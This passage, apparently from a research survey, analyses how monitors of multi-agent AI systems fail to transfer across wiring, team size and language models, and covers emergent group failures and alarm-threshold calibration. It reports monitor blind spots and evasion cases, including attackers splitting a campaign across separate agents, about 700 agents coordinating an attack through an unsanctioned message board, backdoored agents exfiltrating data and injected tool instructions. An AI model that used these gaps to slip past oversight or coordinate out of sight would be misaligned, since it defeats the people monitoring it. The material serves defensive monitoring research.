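Detectors trained on random wiring scored 0.80 to 0.85 on chains, trees and stars, while detectors trained on those fixed wirings scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on random wiring. Part of this gap is not due to transfer, because random wiring is harder even for a detector trained on it. A fairer comparison is with a detector trained on the wiring used in the test. By that measure, detectors moved from random to fixed wiring lost about 0.03 to 0.06, and those moved from fixed to random lost 0.11 to 0.15. The second loss is severe, since even a detector trained on random wiring scores only 0.20 above guessing there. Each figure comes from a single training run, but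 with 400 test tasks the standard error is at most about 0.03, so the larger losses are unlikely to be due to chance.

Random wiring is probably harder because it often isolates the agent that gives the final answer. If each possible channel exists independently with probability 0.2, that agent receives no messages in $0.8^3$, or 51%, of four-agent systems, and its score can then reflect only its own text. The last agent in a chain always receives a message from the one before it, so a detector trained on chains may have learned to rely on evidence that random wiring often removes.

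Yu and colleagues conclude that the remaining barrier is a change in content, not in the shape of the graph, because detectors kept an AUROC of at least 0.847 when moved from one fixed wiring to another. This result is weak support because, ignoring the direction of the links, four agents joined by three links without a loop can form only a chain or a star. The four-agent tree must therefore have the same shape as one of the other two wirings. In systems of eighty agents, the three wirings differ far more.

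The monitor's collapse on random wiring suggests that shape matters, either directly or through its effect on what the agents write. The experiment can't separate these explanations because rerunning the tasks changed both the texts and the arrows. An operator can separate them with almost no extra work by keeping the recorded texts and giving the monitor a different set of arrows. If the scores change a lot, the monitor is sensitive to shape itself. Until someone runs that test on larger systems, the safer choice is to train on varied random wirings, since monitors trained that way did only slightly worse on regular ones.

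### Team size when the monitor is retrained

Yu and colleagues also ran the same 2,000 tasks with three to eight randomly wired agents. The results don't necessarily show that FGLGuard generalizes to larger systems.

| Agents | FGLGuard's AUROC | Chance that the final agent hears from nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.78 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.77 | 26% |
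| 8 | 0.78 | 21% |

Yu and colleagues retrained the detector at every size, so the AUROC measures how well a detector works at the size it was trained on, not how well one trained on four agents would work on eight. They suggest that detection improves because more agents provide more evidence. The last column, calculated assuming independent channels, fits that explanation, since the final agent is less often isolated in a larger team. If the operator kept the number of channels per agent constant, the improvement might disappear.

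Applying the four-agent detector to the recorded eight-agent runs without retraining would be a real test of transfer. A buyer who sees a chart of accuracy against team size should ask whether the vendor trained one monitor for all team sizes or a separate one for each.

### A new language model under the agents

The same caution applies to the experiment in which Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5-nano, the model running the agents, with Qwen3-8B. FGLGuard's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.64 on Agent-SafetyBench and from 0.88 to 0.73 on planted memory attacks. Because they repeated the whole procedure with Qwen3-8B, the fall measures how much harder that model's runs are to judge. They attribute the fall to the smaller model's shorter, noisier texts.

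In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested transfer between models, although with single agents and no graph. The study used 1,198 runs by agents on six language models. Half of the runs had a simulated backdoor, such as a compromised tool that sends data to an outsider. Simple classifiers used 51 measurements of each run, including the pauses between steps, the order of actions and the size of outputs. They were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on and 49.2% of the time on the other five, which is no better than guessing.

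Timing differed most from model to model, while the order of actions was more stable. Sanna trained a classifier on all six models, with the model's name as an input, and it reached 90.6% accuracy, but this helps only with models already in the training data. The accuracy on familiar models may also be inflated, because every backdoored run had to differ noticeably from normal runs on at least two measurements.

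*OpenClawBench* (2026) reports a much better result. Its detector is a language model fine-tuned to find anomalies in records of agents' runs. After training on runs from five models, it had an F1 score of 0.767 on 455 runs from a sixth, compared with 0.793 when the sixth was in the training data. It flagged 16.0% of the runs, which matched the true share of anomalies. The test covered only one unseen model, one training run and one controlled set of tools. Still, the contrast suggests that a detector trained on several models is more likely to work on a new one, especially if it doesn't rely on timing.

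Unsupervised graph monitors can also do worse when the agents run on a different model. The paper that introduced XG-Guard reports an AUROC of about 0.99 on PoisonRAG memory attacks with agents running GPT-4o-mini. Yu and colleagues used the same attack on agents running GPT-5-mini and measured 0.40. The paper warns that companies may update the models behind their services without notice, so an operator can face this problem without having changed anything.

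A new model can also change attack success while detection stays the same. When Miao and colleagues switched from GPT-4o-mini to the weaker Qwen3-8B, BlindGuard's AUROC was similar. But the weaker agents were easier to mislead, so attack success in randomly wired systems under prompt injection rose from 30.0% to 46.0% with BlindGuard and from 42.0% to 75.3% without a monitor.

### Reading activations instead of messages

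One way to avoid problems with wiring is to do without the message graph. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, present AcMAS, which reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. For each response, AcMAS takes the vector $h_i$ from the model's last layer at the final token. It compares this with $\mu$, an average of such vectors from runs known to be harmless:

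$$\delta_i = 1 - \cos(h_i, \mu)$$

If $\delta_i$ is above 0.12, AcMAS flags the agent and pushes its activations back towards $\mu$ while the agent writes a new response, so it can keep working.

This formula includes neither the number of agents nor the connections between them, so accuracy should depend little on size. Xu and colleagues report that it stayed above 97% in systems of 8 to 80 agents, with four different open models. This is more direct evidence than the attack success rates from the scale tests of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, although when attackers are few, overall accuracy can be high even if the monitor misses them.

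AcMAS also performed well when agents did not work in rounds. In many real systems, each agent acts as soon as its own task is ready, so a graph monitor's layers have no common clock to follow. Across five planted attacks, G-Safeguard's F1 score fell from 0.69–0.74 with rounds to 0.41–0.46 without them, while AcMAS stayed at 0.92 or above in both cases. Training a graph monitor on runs without rounds might recover some of the lost performance.

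To use AcMAS, however, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and a separate $\mu$ for each model. AcMAS is also sensitive to the task. When Xu and colleagues computed $\mu$ from 100 harmless runs on common-sense questions and then switched to tasks with tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 harmless runs of the new task made no difference, but adding 300 cut the false-positive rate to 7% and raised the F1 score from 0.49 to 0.92. Discarding the old $\mu$ and computing a new one takes only 50 to 100 runs, according to the paper, but someone has to check that those runs are harmless.

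AcMAS might detect a whole team going wrong together, because $\mu$ comes from earlier runs and not from the other agents in the conversation. This is a guess, since Xu and colleagues tested only planted attacks. In systems that work in rounds, AcMAS also updates $\mu$ using agents it has just classified as normal, so it could miss a slow collective drift.

### A cheap test for each change

Most of these failures would show up in a small test. With 25 safe and 25 unsafe runs from the new system, the AUROC of a monitor that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.08. This is enough to tell a monitor at 0.85 from one that has stopped working, but not 0.70 from 0.75. Before labelling any runs, an operator can compare the monitor's scores on ordinary runs of the old and new systems. A large shift is a warning sign.

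| What changes | How the failure shows | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The monitor flags nearly every run or none, and AUROC is close to 0.5 | Score about 50 labelled runs of the new task without retraining |
| Type of attack | The monitor catches familiar attacks and gives new ones ordinary or even low scores | Leave each type of attack out of training in turn and test on it |
| From planted to organic failures | The monitor finds lone attackers but misses runs in which all the agents go wrong, or flags the agent that objects | Score past runs that are known to have gone wrong, with safe runs for comparison |
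| Wiring | AUROC falls, most of all for agents with an unfamiliar number of senders | Keep the recorded texts and change the arrows, then run a few tasks under the new wiring |
| Language model | Scores on harmless runs jump after a switch or an unannounced update | Repeat a fixed set of harmless tasks and planted attacks regularly and after every known change |
| Timing of agents' work | False alarms and missed attacks both rise when agents stop working in rounds | Run the same tasks and planted attacks with and without rounds |

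## Looking for behaviour that appears only in large populations

The checks so far assume that the right verdict on a run follows the same rule in small and large systems. That assumption can fail, because agents that are harmless in a group of eight can do damage in a group of eighty without behaving any differently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. They soon began polling it 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. If a queue can handle 1,000 requests a second, eight agents that each poll at that rate send 240 and cause no trouble. Eighty send 2,400 and block it, but until the queue fails, each agent's own record looks the same as it would in the smaller group.

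### Why small systems can't settle the question

The general argument has four steps:

1. Two kinds of agent system, A and B, can produce the same runs and deserve the same verdicts whenever they have eight agents or fewer, yet differ at eighty.
2. The monitor's training and test data come only from systems of up to eight agents.
3. What a monitor learns depends on its data, its design and chance. The developer therefore gets the same monitor whether the operator has system A or system B.
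4. The test results are also the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the monitor will work on the large version of the operator's system.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If $D$ is the data from small systems, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is 1 because both systems produce the same small runs. If A and B are the only possibilities and an operator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is B, that probability will still be 10% after a million small runs.

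In the worst case, two systems produce the same record of eighty agents, but the behaviour is harmless in the system with a large queue and dangerous in the one with a small queue. If the record omits the queue's capacity, no monitor can judge both correctly. If their records of large runs differ, one monitor could judge both correctly, but the training data from small systems give no reason to expect that the developer has found that monitor.

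Yehudai and colleagues' theorem assumes that one rule is correct at every size and shows that a network may fail to learn it. But when a behaviour appears only in large populations, data from small runs don't determine which rule is correct, so neither a better network nor more small runs will help.

This argument matters only if behaviour could plausibly change with size. Otherwise it would count against every monitor, since anyone can imagine a system B that matches every test so far and misbehaves later. Two plausible causes of such a change are the overloaded queue and the spread of a compromise from agent to agent. Trusting the monitor therefore requires either evidence from large systems or a reason to think that one rule holds at all sizes.

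### A threshold for spreading

Suppose a compromised agent gets one chance to convert each agent it writes to and succeeds with probability $p = 0.1$. In a system of $N$ agents that all write to one another, the first compromised agent converts on average

$$R = p(N-1)$$

others. If $R$ is below 1, each generation of victims tends to be smaller than the last, and the spread dies out. If $R$ is well above 1, it usually takes off. With these numbers, $R$ reaches 1 at eleven agents.

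| | 8 agents | 80 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents the first compromised agent converts, on average | 0.7 | 7.9 |
| Chance that it converts nobody | 48% | 0.02% |
| Average number compromised in the end | 2.3 | Almost 80 |
| Share of compromised agents a monitor must cut off before they write to anyone, to bring $R$ down to 1 | None | 87% |

A monitor that cuts off 80% of compromised agents in time lowers $R$ to 0.14 in the eight-agent system, which is more than enough to contain the attack, but only to 1.6 in the eighty-agent system, where the attack can still spread widely.

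The compromised agents also differ between small and large systems. In about half of the small runs, the original attacker is the only compromised agent, so a monitor trained on those runs has few examples of victims who have become attackers. In the large system, without intervention, nearly all the compromised agents are such victims. They soon outnumber the honest agents, so BlindGuard would flag the honest ones.

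Whether real attacks spread like this depends on how $p$ changes as agents receive more messages. An agent that reads 79 messages may give each one less weight than an agent that reads seven. If $p$ fell to about 0.009, $R$ would stay at 0.7. If $R$ grew with size, one would expect attack success without a monitor to rise steadily between 20 agents and 80. It didn't in the G-Safeguard tests, which is some evidence against a sharp threshold, but the evidence is weak because the wiring and number of attackers are unknown. An operator can estimate $p$ by counting conversions in small systems, but has to check it again in a larger one.

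### Conventions and committed minorities

Experiments on populations of language-model agents show more directly that group size can change the outcome. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used a naming game in which two agents at a time each choose a name, and both gain points if the names match. Agents remember only their own recent games, and nobody tells them to reach a general agreement. Populations of 24 to 200 agents still settled on a shared name, according to the summary in *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026).

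Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other name. Once there were enough of these agents, all the others switched to that name. The share required ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat. It also depended on the names, since a name that the model favoured was harder to replace.

An eight-agent test can't measure a threshold as low as 2%, because a single committed agent is already 12.5% of the group. If one agent can convert the other seven, the threshold could be anywhere up to about 12.5%. In a system of eighty agents, converting the rest could therefore take two attackers or ten.

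In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the group size in the same kind of game. For one pair of words, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. With GPT-4o and another pair, the share of runs that settled on the same word rose from 63% to 100% as the group grew. The outcome became certain at two agents for one combination of model and words, and at around 10,000 for another. For two word pairs, large Llama populations increasingly failed to agree.

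The largest of these populations were simulated. An agent that remembers its last five games can have 1,365 different memories, so the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word given every possible memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate the population, and the results closely matched runs with live models. They also derived equations that predict where a population will settle in the limit of very large size.

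### Groups that get stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested agents that could see everyone's opinion. In each step, one agent sees a list of the others' opinions and chooses between two positions, such as "cats" and "dogs" or two sides of a political question. Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first position minus the share holding the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the chance of choosing the first almost always followed the formula

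$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent conforms and $h$ measures its own preference. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, an agent chooses the position it prefers 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 3% of the time when they all hold the opposite one.

If $\beta$ is above 1 and $h$ is close enough to zero, a group can stay stuck in the position its members would not choose if they started evenly split. For $\beta = 2$, this happens when $h$ is between −0.27 and 0.27. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the region where this can happen, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5-mini.

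Small groups are much more likely than large ones to leave a position they don't prefer by chance. Suppose everyone starts in that position, with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, and count every $N$ choices as one round. The formula implies that a majority returns to the preferred position after about 60 rounds on average with eight agents, but about five million with eighty, even though the agents follow the same rule in both cases. A 200-round test would therefore almost always show the small group recovering, while the large group would in practice be stuck.

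De Marzo and colleagues also showed that a group can remain in this state after the attackers who caused it withdraw. They added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept that opinion after the added agents had left. On a question outside the region where groups get stuck, the group returned to its original opinion even after an invasion by 225 such agents. For some questions, attackers numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to change its opinion permanently. A monitor that identifies attackers can't find them once they have left, and each remaining agent may pass an individual test.

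In this model, the number of attackers needed grows with the group. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the theory gives 3 attackers for 8 ordinary agents and 23 for 80. In the spreading example, one attacker was enough. An operator therefore needs to know whether agents respond to the share of others who hold a view or whether a single message can convert them.

De Marzo and colleagues measured the response of three models in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 and found the same curve, which is some evidence that the formula holds across sizes. But Flint and colleagues cite an earlier study, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in which fully informed groups failed to reach agreement beyond a certain size. That would happen if conformity weakened as the list of opinions grew, until $\beta$ fell below 1. The two findings may be compatible, because more capable models follow the majority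 more closely. An operator who changes the language model should therefore measure the curve again.

The agents in these experiments give one-word answers, which are easy to analyse but unlike most of the work agents do. An agent that adopts the majority's view on cats and dogs may still refuse to follow the majority in deleting a database. The results show that size effects exist in populations of language models, but not how common they are in working systems.

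### Teams of dozens to a thousand at work

Anthropic also tested teams on a more realistic task, building a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared program fell, steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, teams running these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, and many of the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts because their agents rarely worked on the same files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. The effect of team size on behaviour therefore depends on the model, and a monitor that learned what normal teamwork looks like in a small team could misjudge a large one.

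Identical agents also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started together in an early version of the experiment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Duplicate names are a nuisance, but if many agents made the same security mistake, they would all fail at once and a monitor would have no outlier to find.

In September 2026, dozens of agents directed by a researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger team, made up of a lead agent and 999 helpers, that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher's direction. This team started from a list of intermediate statements and 47 lemmas proved in the earlier work.

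Some problems appeared only as the team grew. A single machine shared by all the agents reached its limits at about 100 of them, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The developers then gave every agent its own virtual machine and added a shared database and code repository for coordinating the work.

The message graph is hard to define in this design because the agents leave notes in the database instead of writing to one another directly. A monitor's developer could draw an arrow from every agent to every possible reader, which gives 999,000 arrows, or treat the database as a hub with 1,000 neighbours. Either graph is very different from any graph in an eight-agent training set. The experiment's safeguards included a classifier that checked every command and file edit before it ran, and this kind of check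 doesn't need a message graph.

A graph can also miss channels that the operator doesn't know about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A message graph based on the intended design would have had no arrows. The incident provides little evidence about how well monitors work, because OpenAI had turned its monitoring off for these evaluations, as Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

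### Reasons to expect one rule at every size

Many failures need only a few agents. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, groups of three to eight sellers began fixing prices almost immediately when they had a private channel. In another experiment, three agents with conflicting instructions sabotaged one another's work with self-replicating malware. Eight-agent tests could reveal both problems. Some verdicts don't depend on the number of agents, such as the verdict that an agent caused a breach by sending a customer's password to a stranger.

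*DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes this local view further. It breaks a run into small steps, in which an agent responds to a message, forwards it, discards it, waits or submits a final answer. It then links patterns in the graph of these steps to errors such as lost or duplicated work. Correcting these errors during a run made teams more efficient, particularly on difficult tasks with many agents. This suggests that many failures in large teams consist of local events that a monitor can recognise.

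But the spreading example is local too, since each conversion involves only two agents. A monitor might recognise a conversion equally well in a system of any size, yet the damage still jumps once the system has more than about eleven agents. Being able to recognise local failures is therefore a reason to trust a monitor's scores on individual agents, but not to expect that acting on those scores will contain an attack.

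Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the risk of ideas spreading between agents is currently easy to mitigate. However, he suggests this may partly be because ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate.

Another reason for optimism is that operators often build large systems from small teams. If eighty agents work in ten separate teams of eight, a compromised agent still converts only 0.7 others on average. Connections between teams weaken this protection. If each team's leader also writes to the nine other leaders, a compromised leader converts 1.6 others. The teams also need separate resources, because ten teams that use the same queue can overload it without exchanging a message.

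Limits enforced by ordinary code are therefore among the best reasons to expect similar behaviour in larger populations. Code can cap how many others each agent writes to and how often it uses a shared resource, and can reserve part of that resource for each team. Instructions in the agents' prompts are weaker because agents may ignore them, and the METR case shows that even intended isolation can fail.

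A measured rule for how individual agents behave can also justify extrapolation. In the naming game, the researchers could list every memory an agent might have and calculate what a population of any size would do. An agent that reads documents and writes code has far too many possible inputs for this. The method is more practical for a narrow question, such as how often an agent repeats a false claim when a given share of its neighbours makes it. The operator then has to show that the answer stays the same as the number of neighbours grows.

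A smooth trend from 8 to 16 to 32 agents is helpful but weaker evidence. It rules out thresholds within that range but not above it, and some of the size effects in Flint and colleagues' simulations persisted in populations of up to about 10,000 agents.

### When nobody sees the whole graph

An operator may run only eight agents and still be part of a large population. Suppose ten organisations each run eight agents, and all eighty write to one another. Each organisation can see the messages that its own agents send or receive, which covers 1,208 of the 6,320 channels, or 19%. Its monitor watches eight agents, the same number it was trained on. If a compromised agent converts each other agent with probability 0.1, it converts on average 0.7 agents inside its own organisation and 7.2 outside. An organisation that looks only at its own agents would conclude that the attack is dying out, when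 it is spreading across the whole population.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who can act on such a problem. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can inspect and change the whole system. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, no single organisation can do this alone. The open internet has no central authority, and failures can appear at the scale of the whole population.

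Attackers can exploit the divisions between agents. Anderson describes how a hacking group split a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the combined purpose, even though all the tasks ran on Anthropic's own model. If the attackers had spread the tasks across several companies' models, no company would have seen all of them.

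Training a monitor jointly, as with FGLGuard, doesn't solve this, because each organisation's copy still scores only the messages that organisation can see. To detect the spread in the example, the ten organisations would have to share some facts about current incidents, such as how many agents each has found compromised and which outside agents those agents had heard from. They wouldn't need to share the messages themselves.

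Commercial tools offer little help so far. Telukunta and colleagues assessed 22 tools for managing agents and found that none fully covered behaviour that emerges from groups. They judged the tools from public information and against their own framework, so they may have missed some capabilities. Even a complete tool would need data from every organisation involved. Organisations that share a platform can make reporting a condition of joining it. On the open internet, an operator can limit which outside agents its own agents deal with, but can't require other operators to report anything.

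## Setting the alarm threshold when there are many more agents

A monitor can rank agents as well among eighty as among eight and still become unusable, because every additional honest agent is another chance of a false alarm. AUROC doesn't reflect the number of honest agents, because it compares one bad agent with one honest agent at a time.

### More agents, more false alarms

Suppose the alarm threshold gives each honest agent a 1% chance of a false alarm per round, the errors are independent, and the monitor catches 90% of attackers. In a system of $n$ agents with no attackers, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is $1-(1-0.01)^n$.

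| | 8 agents | 80 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm per round, no attackers | 7.7% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| Share of alarms that are correct, 3 attackers | 98% | 78% | 21% |
| Share of alarms that are correct, 37.5% attackers | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The monitor catches an average of 2.7 of the three attackers at every size. The average number of false alarms rises from 0.05 with 8 agents (5 of them honest) to 0.77 with 80 agents (77 honest) and 9.97 with 1,000 agents (997 honest).

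Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the recall $r$, the false-positive rate $f$ and the attacker share $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so precision stays the same as the system grows if the proportion of attackers doesn't change. But precision can still be low. If 1% of agents are attackers, it is 48% at any system size. In the usual test systems, three of the eight agents are attackers, so precision measured there is much higher than it would be where attackers are rare.

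False alarms also add up over rounds. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over three rounds is 21% for eight agents and 91% for eighty. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) argues that operators should count false alarms per task or run, because that is the level at which false alarms affect them.

The same arithmetic applies to SAIGuard, whose threshold lies about three standard deviations above a typical error. If harmless errors followed a bell curve, each agent's error would exceed the threshold 0.135% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a round would then be 1.1% with eight agents and 10% with eighty.

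### When agents' errors are correlated

Agents that run on the same language model and read one another's messages often get high scores together. Gao gives bounds that hold however the errors are related. If each of $n$ agents has a false-positive rate of $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm is between $p$ and the smaller of $np$ and 1. For eighty agents with a 1% rate, the chance is between 1% and 80%.

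The chance of any false alarm in a round is lowest, at 1%, when the monitor's errors on all eighty agents coincide. The monitor then raises no false alarms in 99 rounds out of 100 and flags all eighty agents in the remaining one. The average is 0.8 false alarms per round, the same as with independent errors. Someone who reviews alarms by hand might prefer one bad round in a hundred to false alarms spread over many rounds, but a monitor that cuts off agents automatically would shut down the whole system in that round. If the eighty agents work in ten teams and the monitor's errors coincide only within each team, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 9.6%.

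Message passing can cause correlated errors. In *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect anomalies in graphs such as shopping and social networks. When they added a new kind of normal node, the anomaly scores of familiar normal nodes also rose. The increase was greater for nodes with a larger share of unfamiliar neighbours, but even nodes with no unfamiliar direct neighbours were affected. In an agent system, a new team doing unfamiliar but harmless work could therefore cause false alarms in the teams it writes to. Because the system-level false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the per-agent rate alone, an evaluator has to count the rounds or runs with at least one false alarm.

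### How strict the threshold has to be

To keep the chance of a false alarm per round at 5%, the per-agent rate $p$ has to satisfy $(1-p)^n = 0.95$ if errors are independent, so

$$p = 1 - 0.95^{1/n}$$

Dividing 5% by the number of agents gives nearly the same rate, and Gao's upper bound shows that this simpler rule is safe however the agents' errors are correlated. The rule may be much stricter than necessary if those errors tend to coincide.

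A stricter threshold misses more attackers. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a bell curve, and attackers' scores follow the same curve shifted up far enough for the monitor to catch 90% of attackers at a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor's AUROC is 0.995 however many agents there are.

| Agents | Per-agent false-positive rate | Recall at that rate | Harmless scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
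| 8 | 0.64% | 87% | 468 |
| 80 | 0.064% | 65% | 4,673 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 39% | 58,404 |

The last column comes from a formula that Gao uses. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than $\alpha$, an evaluator needs at least $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-\alpha)$ independent harmless scores and must set the threshold at the highest one. Measuring the rate takes more data than bounding it. If the rate is 0.064%, an evaluator would need about 15,600 scores to see ten false alarms, and the standard error would still be about a third of the estimate.

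Scores from the same run are rarely independent, so it is better to set the threshold using only the highest score that any agent got in each run. This accounts for correlation between agents and between rounds. The target is then a false alarm in 5% of runs, and 59 attack-free runs are enough for a system of any size. The threshold is cautious because it is the highest of the 59 values. With more runs, the evaluator can choose a lower threshold and catch more attackers.

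The runs have to come from the large system, but this needn't take many more model calls. Collecting 4,673 scores from eight-agent systems takes 585 runs, or 4,680 agent calls per round. That approach also relies on the scores being independent and unaffected by system size. Fifty-nine runs with eighty agents take 4,720 calls per round, although each prompt may be longer because agents receive more messages.

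Gao's experiments show that a monitor can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm. They used monitors that read the activations of single language models, with no message graph. In one test, a monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction injected through a tool. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. On the same benchmark, thresholds set for 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% for the main monitors. Gao calculates that an excess this large would be very unlikely by chance for the activation monitor, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. Another test had only 23 independent harmless units for calibration, but setting a threshold for even 10% false alarms requires 29.

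### Thresholds that don't carry over

A threshold can fail even when the number of agents stays the same. Yu and colleagues set BlindGuard's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate and ran it on ordinary question-answering tasks with no attacks. The monitor blocked between 12% and 30% of these harmless runs, and the system's accuracy fell by up to 10.7 percentage points. They attribute this to the monitor normalizing scores within each graph, so the same score can mean different things in different runs.

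Changing the number of agents can make this worse. Suppose a monitor expresses each score as the number of standard deviations above the run's average. Among eight agents, no score can exceed 2.65, because an extreme agent also raises the average and the standard deviation. Among eighty, the limit is 8.9. A threshold of 2.7 would never produce an alarm in the small system, so tests there couldn't be used to estimate how often it would produce one in the large system.

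A threshold can also fail by producing no alarms. This happened when Yu and colleagues used an FGLGuard detector trained on other kinds of task, and calibration raised its threshold to 1.0. It also happened with *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures while an agent is still working. With thresholds set for 10% false alarms, 25 of its 48 experimental runs raised no alert on any test case. PrefixGuard sorts situations into a limited number of risk levels, and so many successful calibration cases had reached the highest level that alerting on it would have exceeded the 10% limit. The threshold therefore had to exclude even that level, so nothing could trigger an alert. On one benchmark, τ²-Bench, the best-performing setting did work, with a recall of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

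Planting a few known attacks in the large system would quickly expose a monitor that never raises an alarm.

### Calibrating under a false-alarm budget

FGLGuard's threshold $\tau^*$ is the one with the highest recall within a false-alarm budget:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \text{recall}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(\tau) \le \rho$$

FPR is the share of harmless runs that the monitor blocks, and $\rho$ is the highest FPR allowed, usually 10%. After training, each operator scores some of its own labelled runs and sends only the scores and labels to the server. The server pools them and tries each observed score, plus a grid of values 0.01 apart, as the threshold. It picks the threshold with the highest recall among those whose FPR is at most $\rho$, and breaks ties by choosing the lower FPR.

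When all the calibration runs are harmless, the method picks the lowest threshold that fits the budget. With 100 runs and a budget of 5%, it sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. With 19 runs, blocking even one would exceed the budget, so it sets the threshold to 1 and the monitor never blocks anything.

Small calibration sets may explain some of the uneven results when operators worked alone. Yu and colleagues report that four separately trained monitors on AgentDojo left attack success rates between 15.9% and 39.8%, because some thresholds were too high to be useful and others blocked almost at random. If each operator set aside 10% of its data for calibration, as on Agent-SafetyBench, it had only about five runs for setting its threshold.

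Yu and colleagues prove that FGLGuard stays within its budget on the calibration data, but they don't prove that it will on new data. In their tests on new runs with a 5% budget, it blocked 0% to 5% of harmless runs on six sets of general tasks, while a language model acting as judge blocked 17% to 54%. The new runs involved the same kinds of task and did not include larger systems.

False alarms become more common as the number of agents grows, because FGLGuard scores an answer by taking the highest score among the final agent and the agents that write to it. With more senders, that maximum is more likely to be high. Suppose each honest agent independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and each other agent has a 20% chance of writing to the final agent. The false-alarm rate for the final answer is 1.6% with four agents and 15.5% with eighty. Yu and colleagues show that recalibrating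 on the maximum score brings false alarms back within the budget, but the operator has to use runs with the new number of agents.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods turn any monitor's scores into false-alarm rates with a guarantee for new data. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses one to check claims that AI agents make while managing an energy system. Given $m$ scores from harmless cases, a new case with score $s$ gets the p-value

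$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{m + 1}$$

If two of 99 harmless calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, the p-value is 0.03. Flagging every case with a p-value of at most 5% gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however poor the monitor is. This guarantee requires the new harmless score and the calibration scores to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely.

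The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher false-alarm rate. Because the guarantee is only an average, 19 harmless runs are enough for a conformal threshold at 5%, while Gao's method needs 59 to be 95% confident that the particular threshold it sets keeps to that rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) also gives this stronger kind of guarantee, with a bound that holds at every threshold at once.

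*GridAnchor* adjusts the cut-off for the number of claims it checks, and a monitor could do the same for agents. The monitor would sort the $n$ agents' p-values from lowest to highest, find the largest $i$ for which the $i$th p-value is at most $qi/n$, and flag the first $i$ agents. This aims to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, at or below $q$. In a system with no attackers, every flag is wrong, so keeping it there also limits the chance of any false alarm to $q$.

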